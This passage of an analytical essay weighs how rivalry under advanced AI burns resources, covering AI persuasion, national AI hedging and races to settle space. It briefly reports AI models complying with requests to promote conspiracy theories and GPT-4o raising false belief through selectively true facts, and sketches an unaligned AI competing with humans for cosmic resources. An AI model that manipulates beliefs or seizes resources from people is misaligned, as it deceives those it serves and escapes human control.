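The companies that supply AI can also make a contest uneven. When researchers asked models to promote conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused and reduced belief in them by 14 points, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that suppliers could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have access to the best AI. Two rivals could then spend the same amount and get unequal results.

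### How much attention there is to win

Persuasion might stay cheap because people have limited attention. In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter imagined that groups wanting to hand power to AI fund 99% of all AI-made content and groups wanting humans to keep power fund 1%. The commenter thought the smaller budget might still be enough to make content about as engaging as people can find any content. If so, the other side's extra spending would gain it almost no influence, and people would choose whichever message they liked better.

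The commenter compared this with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because no writer on the king's side was nearly as witty, whereas AI could supply wit to everyone.

If this is right, rivals have little reason to keep spending once their content stops improving, and the burned fraction stays small. But a campaign also has to reach people, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital content varies far more in reach than in persuasiveness. Once everyone's messages are equally good, rivals might compete to own the platforms or to appear first in the feed. Much of that money would be transferred rather than burned, as with Greenblatt's bribes, because the platform's owner could still spend it.

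The audience's time can't be transferred in the same way. If two campaigns each hold a 14-minute conversation with 10 million voters, the voters spend about 4.7 million hours on it, or more than 2,300 years of full-time work. Running the AI might cost very little, and a campaign's budget doesn't include the voters' time. Not all of that time is a loss, since some voters would enjoy the conversations or learn something.

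Jan Kulveit argued that culture largely creates people's preferences, so whoever produces most of the culture also influences what people will demand. He was replying to Tom Davidson, who had argued that people will keep control of culture as long as they have most of the money, because they decide what to watch and read. Davidson also expected people to copy those whose choices visibly made them happier and more successful. Kulveit gave the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power, that influence right-wing debate in the United States and even what Elon Musk thinks.

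Davidson answered that people would own the AI that produces culture. Another participant doubted that this would help much, since people already produce clickbait for money and could tell their AI to do the same.

Kulveit's example supports the view that persuasion is cheap, since those accounts spend very little. It also suggests that wealth is a poor defence against persuasion. If he is right, rivalry over culture could burn few resources and still leave people much worse off.

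The accounting identity would miss that loss, because realized value depends on a group's own standards. Suppose a rival persuades a group to use its 90 units for something its members would once have considered worthless. They have lost nothing by their new standards, even though they have lost everything by their old ones. Some changes of mind are improvements, and Christiano accepts that people should welcome certain kinds of argument. But it is hard to tell those arguments from manipulation when the AI that might help takes its goals from the person who has just changed their mind.

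Persuasion could also become much more decisive if people settle important questions by majority vote. To make the strongest case he can against his own view, Davidson describes a truth-seeking minority that keeps its share of the wealth but loses a vote on how to use the stars. The minority can copy other people's investments, but that doesn't give it a majority. In a close vote with that much at stake, even a small lasting change in opinion would be worth a lot of spending.

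### The price of not listening

A group could protect itself from persuasion by limiting its exposure to outside ideas. Greenblatt accepts that keeping up with rivals might in principle require this, and might also require people to live in shelters that protect against biological attack. Christiano expects people to accept physical protection fairly readily, but thinks cutting themselves off from other people would be a much greater sacrifice.

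Little of that sacrifice would show up as spending. Suppose a community spends 2% of its resources on a shelter and on filtering its messages. If half of what its members value depends on friends, travel and conversation outside the community, they have lost about half of their realized value. Two communities that did this would keep equal shares, and an observer who counted only resources would see only the 2% loss.

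Isolation might also make a group's beliefs worse. Judges in the debate experiments improved when they heard two opposing AIs, but not when they heard only one. An aligned AI should be more honest than an advocate with an assigned position, but a group that hears only from that AI has fewer ways to notice mistakes.

A less drastic defence would be to let people talk to anyone and have their own AI correct what they hear. The corrections in the conspiracy experiments worked well, at least when they came straight after the false claims. But checking facts wouldn't be enough. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly by choosing true facts that gave a false impression. To guard against this, an AI would have to judge what a message leaves out, and its owner would have to trust it with a great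 deal of influence over their beliefs.

### A reserve against an attack that never comes

Hedging means holding reserves, duplicates or shelters in case a rival does something harmful. Suppose two groups have 100 units each, and each sets aside 20 in case the other attacks. If neither attacks and the 20 units went into bunkers with no other use, each group has 80 left. Their shares are still equal, and the burned fraction is 20%.

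If each group held the 20 units as cash instead, it would lose only what the money could have earned, which depends on growth.

| Reserve | Without a reserve | With a reserve | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers, no growth | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Cash held for ten years, 5% annual growth | 163 | 150 | 8% |
| Cash held for ten years, resources double every year | 102,400 | 81,940 | 20% |

If advanced AI makes the economy grow as fast as some people expect, idle cash would be almost as wasteful as an unused bunker. The 20 units would still be there after ten years, but they would be trivial compared with the economy.

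The reserve may have been sensible even if no attack came. Suppose an unprepared group would have 100 units without an attack and 20 after one, while a group with a reserve would have 80 either way. The reserve leaves the group 20 units worse off if there is no attack and 60 better off if there is one, so it is worth having when the chance of an attack is above 25%. The lack of an attack doesn't prove that the chance was lower, because the reserve may have discouraged the rival.

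### Countries that want their own AI

Governments are hedging against losing access to other countries' AI. According to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026), more than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with dedicated spending on their own computing capacity.

SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes Britain's £1.1 billion plan as a practical step towards national control over critical digital resources. In an open letter, British technology executives called for £20 billion and warned that the country could lose resilience and influence (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). Even £20 billion is less than 1% of Britain's annual output of roughly £3 trillion.

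Supporters of these programmes can now cite real cases. Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, took American restrictions on Anthropic as a sign that Britain can't rely on its allies and should build more of the technology itself.

Only the extra cost of independence counts as hedging. If a country spends £10 billion on computing capacity that it could have bought abroad for £8 billion, it has paid £2 billion for protection against being cut off. The other £8 billion pays for capacity it would have wanted anyway. A national programme may also produce better models for local languages, which would offset some of the £2 billion.

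A country can spend to become more resilient without making any other country less so, but influence is largely relative. According to the World Economic Forum article, governments increasingly see AI capacity as a source of both standing and influence, which suggests that some of their spending on it is competitive in the strict sense.

The hedge may also fail to protect the country that pays for it. *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* (Chang, 2026) describes a Stanford report on the "sovereign" products that Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI sell to governments. These products often give a country more control over where its systems are and whose laws apply, but not over the underlying technology. A country that still needs American chips and software could pay the extra £2 billion and remain exposed to much of the risk it wanted to avoid.

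The World Economic Forum article argues that countries do better by managing their dependence on others than by building everything from scratch. One way to do this is to hedge together. *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) argues that middle powers need a workaround, and sees this thinking behind Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's visit to Europe in September. If five countries each trained a similar model, they would pay for the same work five times. They could instead train one together and each keep a copy, so no partner could later take it away. Computing capacity is harder to share because two countries can't use the same chip at once, and the others would have to trust whichever country housed the chips.

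## Whether a race for space would burn most of what it wins

Rivals could later burn vastly more resources among the stars than on Earth. Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could shape the long run, notes in *How to Make the Future Better* that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) estimates that an advanced civilisation could reach about 10²² stars.

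Rivals who burned 1% of that total while competing for the stars would lose as much as 10²⁰ solar systems. For anyone who values distant stars, how much is lost in the long run therefore depends almost entirely on the race for space.

### A frontier without property rights

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asks how settlers would behave if nobody controlled the settlement of space. He treats stars as oases in a desert. A seed, which is a machine that can build a colony and copy itself, lands at an oasis and starts to grow. Eventually the colony launches seeds of its own, and most of them fail on the way or hit dust. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so the first seed to arrive keeps it.

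The number of new colonies that each colony founds is

seeds launched × chance that a seed survives the trip

A colony that waits longer can launch more seeds, but they leave later. Suppose a patient colony waits 100 years and launches 1,000 seeds, of which one in 100 survives, so it founds ten colonies. A hasty colony waits 50 years and launches 100 seeds with the same survival rate, so it founds only one. The hasty settlers don't multiply, but they gain 50 years at every stop. After 100 stops they are 5,000 years ahead, and the patient settlers behind them find every good oasis on that path occupied.

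Hanson assumes that settlers differ enough, and race for long enough, for this kind of selection to decide who is at the front. The settlers there move at the fastest average speed that doesn't make their numbers shrink. If their colonies founded more than one new colony each on average, settlers who left a little earlier could still survive and pull ahead. So each colony at the very front founds just one new colony on average, and everything else it launches is lost.

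*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) supports the idea of selection for speed. In its model, fast expanders come to dominate the universe even if they appear much less often than slow ones.

Hanson's model predicts large regions of unused resources behind the front, although his paper's title suggests that settlers burn everything. Settlers at the front want only what they can use quickly. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later and less technical account, Hanson explains that a colony sends out seeds when its growth starts to slow and doesn't care what happens afterwards to the place it settled. The few settlers who stay behind mostly want to catch up, so they don't begin slow projects such as extracting the rest. If settlers can quickly use only a tenth of a star system's resources, the race burns at most that tenth, and the rest remains for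 anyone willing to stay.

In a 1998 discussion of the problem with Hanson, Wei Dai suggested that settlers could attack the descendants of anyone who broke the rules, and that settlers with a common ancestry might respect one another's claims. Hanson replied that catching a cheat who has slipped ahead of the front takes roughly exponentially more resources the further ahead the cheat is. Settlers in a region that obeyed the rules would also still fear falling behind their neighbours. Wei Dai pointed out that if property rights were perfect, rivals could divide the stars before anyone left home, and each could then settle its own part at its own pace.

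Hanson thinks the chance to impose such rules lasts only while the economy near Earth is growing or innovating quickly, because during that period later, richer expeditions can still overrun anyone who cheats early. He estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants. Even as a lower bound, this is a much weaker claim than a forecast that rivals will burn most of the universe.

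### Racing first and using the resources later

In 2012, Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, questioned whether the fastest settlers would displace everyone else. He imagined a race between Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy people, and Locusts, who want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand as fast as the Locusts if they wait until they reach the most distant galaxies before using resources for happy lives.

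Their probes need to carry only an extra instruction, either to do this or to obey orders that arrive later. In Shulman's example, the extra data slows a probe by one part in a trillion, so when the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians are a hundredth of a light year behind. Luck, such as a collision or a longer gap between stars, would matter far more.

In an endless universe, even this handicap would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything. But in our universe the race has an end, because expansion carries distant galaxies permanently out of reach. Sandberg's figures put the limit at about 15 billion light years.

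The limit also affects how much is worth burning. A colony near the start has a vast region ahead of it, so a slightly faster probe might win many galaxies. Eudaimonians in the last reachable galaxy would have no reason to burn anything, because there would be nothing left to reach. Shulman expects them to cut back well before they get that far.

How much this saves depends on the number of stops. Suppose galaxies are spread evenly and settlers cross the reachable region in hops of equal length. They burn part of every galaxy along the way, but nothing in the last layer.

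| Hops to the edge | Resources in the last layer | Burned if settlers use up everything before it | Burned if they use up a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| 2 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 7% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% | 10% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 10% |

If settlers can fly directly to every galaxy, the race burns almost nothing beyond the resources used at home. If they travel in hundreds of short hops instead, sparing the last layer saves very little, and Shulman's argument relies on settlers cutting back much earlier.

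Hanson agreed that patient settlers could end up with a large share of the unburned resources if they started with control of much of the front and initially competed as hard as everyone else. But he said this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control." Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience.

Shulman's reply is strong if the builders can align their probes. Machines can compare spare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so the instruction to stop racing should mutate far less than an animal's genes do. But if the builders can't align the probes, accurate copying only preserves the faulty instructions.

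Even with perfect self-control, the Eudaimonians protect their share by burning resources, as the Locusts do. Shulman accepts that they would do this wherever it made them noticeably faster.

### What speed costs

In his exchange with Ryan Greenblatt, Wei Dai quoted an AI-written argument that a probe needs ever more energy as it approaches the speed of light, so racers would have to turn almost everything they own into propulsion. Another participant objected that going from, say, 99.9% to 99.99% of light speed would hardly help. Wei Dai conceded that the argument wasn't conclusive.

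Sandberg's formula puts numbers on this. Suppose a civilisation has resources with mass R. It turns a fraction f into probes and converts the rest entirely into energy to launch them. A mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). Setting the energy needed equal to the energy available gives

(γ − 1) × fRc² = (1 − f) × Rc²

so γ = 1/f, and the speed is

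v = c√(1 − f²)

The table applies this to a journey of a million light years. The last column uses Sandberg's rule that settlers who stop often to accelerate again can eventually reach a distance proportional to their speed.

| Fraction of mass in probes (f) | Speed | Years behind a light signal | Part of the reachable volume they can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87c | 155,000 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.995c | 5,000 | 98.5% |
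| 0.01 | 0.99995c | 50 | Nearly 100% |

A civilisation with no rivals would still have good reason to go from 0.87c to 0.995c, because it could then settle 50% more volume before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach. The energy used for this isn't competitive spending. Going from 0.995c to 0.99995c takes ten times as much energy per kilogram of probe and adds only about 1.5% to the volume. Nearly all of that extra energy would go towards arriving before someone else.

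If two probes leave for the same star on the same day, the slightly faster one arrives almost 5,000 years earlier and, under Hanson's rules, gets the whole star. So the objection that a little more speed hardly helps is right for a lone settler but wrong for a race, unless something stops both rivals from going any faster.

Sandberg finds several limits on speed:

- **Braking.** A probe has to slow down when it arrives. At 0.995c with a perfect rocket, it needs about 20 kilograms at launch for every kilogram of cargo. With the fusion rocket in Sandberg's formula, it would need more than 80 billion. A magnetic sail, or the expansion of the universe, might do some of the braking instead.
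- **Dust.** By Sandberg's formula, a 30-gram probe could break apart if it hit a 2.5-microgram grain at more than about 13% of light speed. A one-tonne probe might survive the same grain at 0.99999c.
- **Heat.** At high speed, the thin gas between stars acts like a beam of protons. It would heat a cube one metre across to the melting point of iron at about 0.997c. A thin rod a metre long could reach about 0.99995c.

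A settler with more resources can raise the limits on dust and heat by using a heavier shield or a better shape. But unless settlers find materials much stronger than ordinary molecules, extra energy eventually stops adding useful speed.

### Faster ships or more ships

Sandberg finds that if two groups start from the same place at the same time and can see each other's plans, the richer one takes everything. It sends the same probes to the same places as its rival and uses its extra resources to make its own probes faster.

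Suppose one group has 60 units of resources and the other has 40, and each builds 4 units of probes. By the formula, the richer group's probes fly at γ = 15 and the poorer group's at γ = 10. Over a distance of a million light years, the richer group's probes arrive about 2,800 years earlier. The richer group reaches every star first, so it takes the whole prize.

This contradicts the idea that rivals keep their shares by copying each other, because the poorer group copies its rival's plan perfectly and still gets nothing. In Christiano's example, humans with 99% of resources would take everything from an unaligned AI with 1%. An AI that had gained the larger share could do the same to the humans.

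The poorer group could instead build only 1 unit of probes, reach γ = 40 and beat its rival to a quarter of the stars. Under full transparency, the richer group sees this and speeds up its own probes to those stars, though it may have to give up others for a while. The poorer group does better if it can keep its targets secret.

The poorer group can also win if the richer one makes a mistake. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches directly at a star 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its rival, which can reach only 0.55c at first, would take 361 years to fly there directly. If the rival settles nearby stars first and uses their resources to make the final trip faster, it arrives after 214 years. The richer group could have prevented this by claiming the nearby stars itself.

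A speed limit makes the shares stable again. If no probe can fly faster than γ = 12, the richer group can launch 5 units of probes at top speed and the poorer group 3.3. Neither can outrun the other, so who gets a star depends on whose probe happens to survive. Sandberg compares the probes to lottery tickets. The richer group has 60% of them and can expect about 60% of the stars.

But in a lottery, both groups gain by buying more tickets. Wei Dai's model of two galaxies uses this rule, which supports his view that settlers could gain by sending more ships even after extra speed became useless.

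Greenblatt's strongest reply is that the solar system is tiny compared with what rivals could win in space. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) estimates that the sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to light speed to every star in the Milky Way and all the galaxies beyond it. Even if rivals used up the entire solar system trying to win, they would burn one part in 10²² of what they could reach. They could burn a large fraction only if they raced again with what they had won.

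Wei Dai suggests that direct flights may not be practical beyond about ten times the usual distance between neighbouring galaxies. If that distance is 2.5 million light years, as it is between the Milky Way and Andromeda, settlers would need around 600 hops to reach the edge. He also suggests that settlers could use small black holes to convert stars into energy quickly, so each new colony would have the means and the motive to join the next round of the race.

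Whether another round is worthwhile also depends on how fast probes can go. Suppose a probe that uses few resources leaves Earth at 0.995c for a galaxy 10 billion light years away. Another probe leaves at the same speed but stops halfway to harvest a star for 40 years, about the time Sandberg and a co-author once estimated this would take. If it can then build a successor that flies at 0.99995c, the successor reaches the galaxy about 25 million years before the direct probe, and burning the star was well worth it. But if probes can't exceed 0.995c, the successor arrives 40 years after the direct probe, and harvesting the star gains nothing unless the direct probe has failed.

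Greenblatt is probably right if probes can cross most of the reachable universe in one flight and those using few resources already travel close to the maximum speed. Wei Dai's position is stronger if flights have to be short, or if burning more stars still makes ships faster. Sandberg's physics supports Greenblatt's view, but his model includes few generations of settlers, which leaves little room for repeated rounds of burning.

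Sandberg also calculates that a settler launching at γ = 100 million, far beyond what dust and heat would probably allow, would need to harvest material from a region only 464 times the radius needed for γ = 2. Even if the slower launch used a whole solar system, the faster one would use 100 million solar systems, or one in every 100 trillion reachable stars. Sandberg concludes that settling space quickly doesn't require much waste.

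Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers a civilisation that can already see another one expanding when it sets out. Better travel technology helps the latecomer only up to a point, beyond which a higher speed limit gives more to the civilisation that had the head start.

Rivals starting from Earth may have a reason to wait, because over a billion light years, raising a probe's speed by a billionth of the speed of light saves about a year. Sandberg therefore expects rational rivals to delay their launches while technology is still improving, which would give them time to negotiate. But waiting until technology is mature favours the richer side, so the poorer side has a reason to launch early and in secret. If settlers leave without an agreement, they cannot make an enforceable one once they are far apart.

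### Holding on to a star

The argument that the loss would be small also depends on settlers being able to keep what they reach without spending much on defence. Sandberg assumes they can, because a defender able to convert matter into energy can destroy its own resources before an invader captures them.

Suppose an invader spends 5 units to attack a star system worth 100, and the defender has threatened to burn everything if attacked. If the defender does so, the invader loses its 5 units and gains nothing. The threat is fairly believable because the defender would have lost the 100 anyway. It should deter an invader that wants the resources, but not one that wants the defender gone. If the threat fails, the defender burns the whole system by carrying it out.

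Distance also helps defenders. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two neighbouring galaxies whose inhabitants have reached the limits of technology. A laser powered by an entire galaxy could destroy a planet in a fraction of a second and would arrive without warning. But an attacker in Andromeda would be aiming with information that was 5 million years old by the time the beam reached the Milky Way. The beam could hit a star or a planet, whose path is predictable, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that changed course at random.

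A fast projectile could steer towards its target. But if it travelled at 90% of light speed, the defender might have roughly a quarter of a million years to notice it, and would only need to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake, and the exhaust from braking would be visible for thousands of years. Wiblin concludes that mature civilisations probably won't waste much of the universe's resources in the long run.

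To get this safety, the defenders in the analysis have to take their stars apart and spread out over billions of moving habitats, which use energy less efficiently than structures built around a star. If every civilisation gave up 10% of its output to live this way, they would burn 10% of the total without ever fighting. The defenders' advantage is also smaller between neighbouring stars, where an attacker's information is only years or centuries old. Rivals from Earth are likely to start out this close together.

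The commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave defenders an 80% chance of having the advantage in space, reasoning that whoever reaches a resource first can protect it with a small part of what it yields, while an attacker must send a much larger force across a great distance. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space may be easy targets because they can't dodge.

The resulting estimate of a 20% loss from unrestrained Locusts is based on losing everything if attackers have the advantage and nothing if defenders do. If protection used up 5% of everything even when defenders had the advantage, the expected loss would be 24%. With that same protection, but with Locusts destroying only half of everything when attackers had the advantage, it would be 14%.

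A bigger problem is that the estimate covers whether settlers can hold what they have already reached, but leaves out the race to get there. Hanson also assumes that occupied oases are easy to defend, yet his settlers still burn resources to arrive first. A strong defence may even make the race more intense. Forethought points out that if star systems are easy to defend, the first division of them could last indefinitely, so being first would be worth much more.

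### The physical facts that would decide it

The most important unknown is how far a probe can travel without stopping. Hanson assumes that no probe can reliably and quickly cross a million light years in one flight, while Sandberg and Forethought both think direct flights to other galaxies are possible. This depends heavily on dust. If a probe meets one fatal grain every million light years on average, settlers would have to launch about 22,000 probes to get one across 10 million light years. Getting one across 100 million would take more than 10⁴³, which is impossible. If fatal grains were 100 times rarer, three probes would be enough for the longer trip.

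Sandberg notes that older models of interstellar dust included very few large grains, but that newer results suggest there may be more. Astronomers could measure this better without leaving Earth, which would help show how long the hops have to be, how fast a probe can safely fly and how heavy its shield must be.

How much the race burns also depends on how quickly settlers can use up a star. If they have to live on its natural light, which it gives off over billions of years, most of its mass will still be there when the race is over. If they can convert that mass into energy within decades, they could burn all of it to reach the next star.

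Resources may also be worth more if their owners wait, because the universe is getting colder and a civilisation may be able to do far more computing with the same energy at lower temperatures. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. If that is right, rivals who felt forced to use their stars now, before someone else could take them, would lose almost everything they might have had, even if they never fought and nobody's share changed.

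Finally, someone might be able to destroy far more than they own. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that vacuum decay can be triggered at around 40%, and left vacuum decay out of the 80% estimate because it wins nobody any resources. It would spread at close to the speed of light, so moving habitats and sensor networks wouldn't protect anyone. Settlers would have to stop anyone from triggering it anywhere, and a race that scattered unsupervised probes across billions of galaxies would make that much harder.
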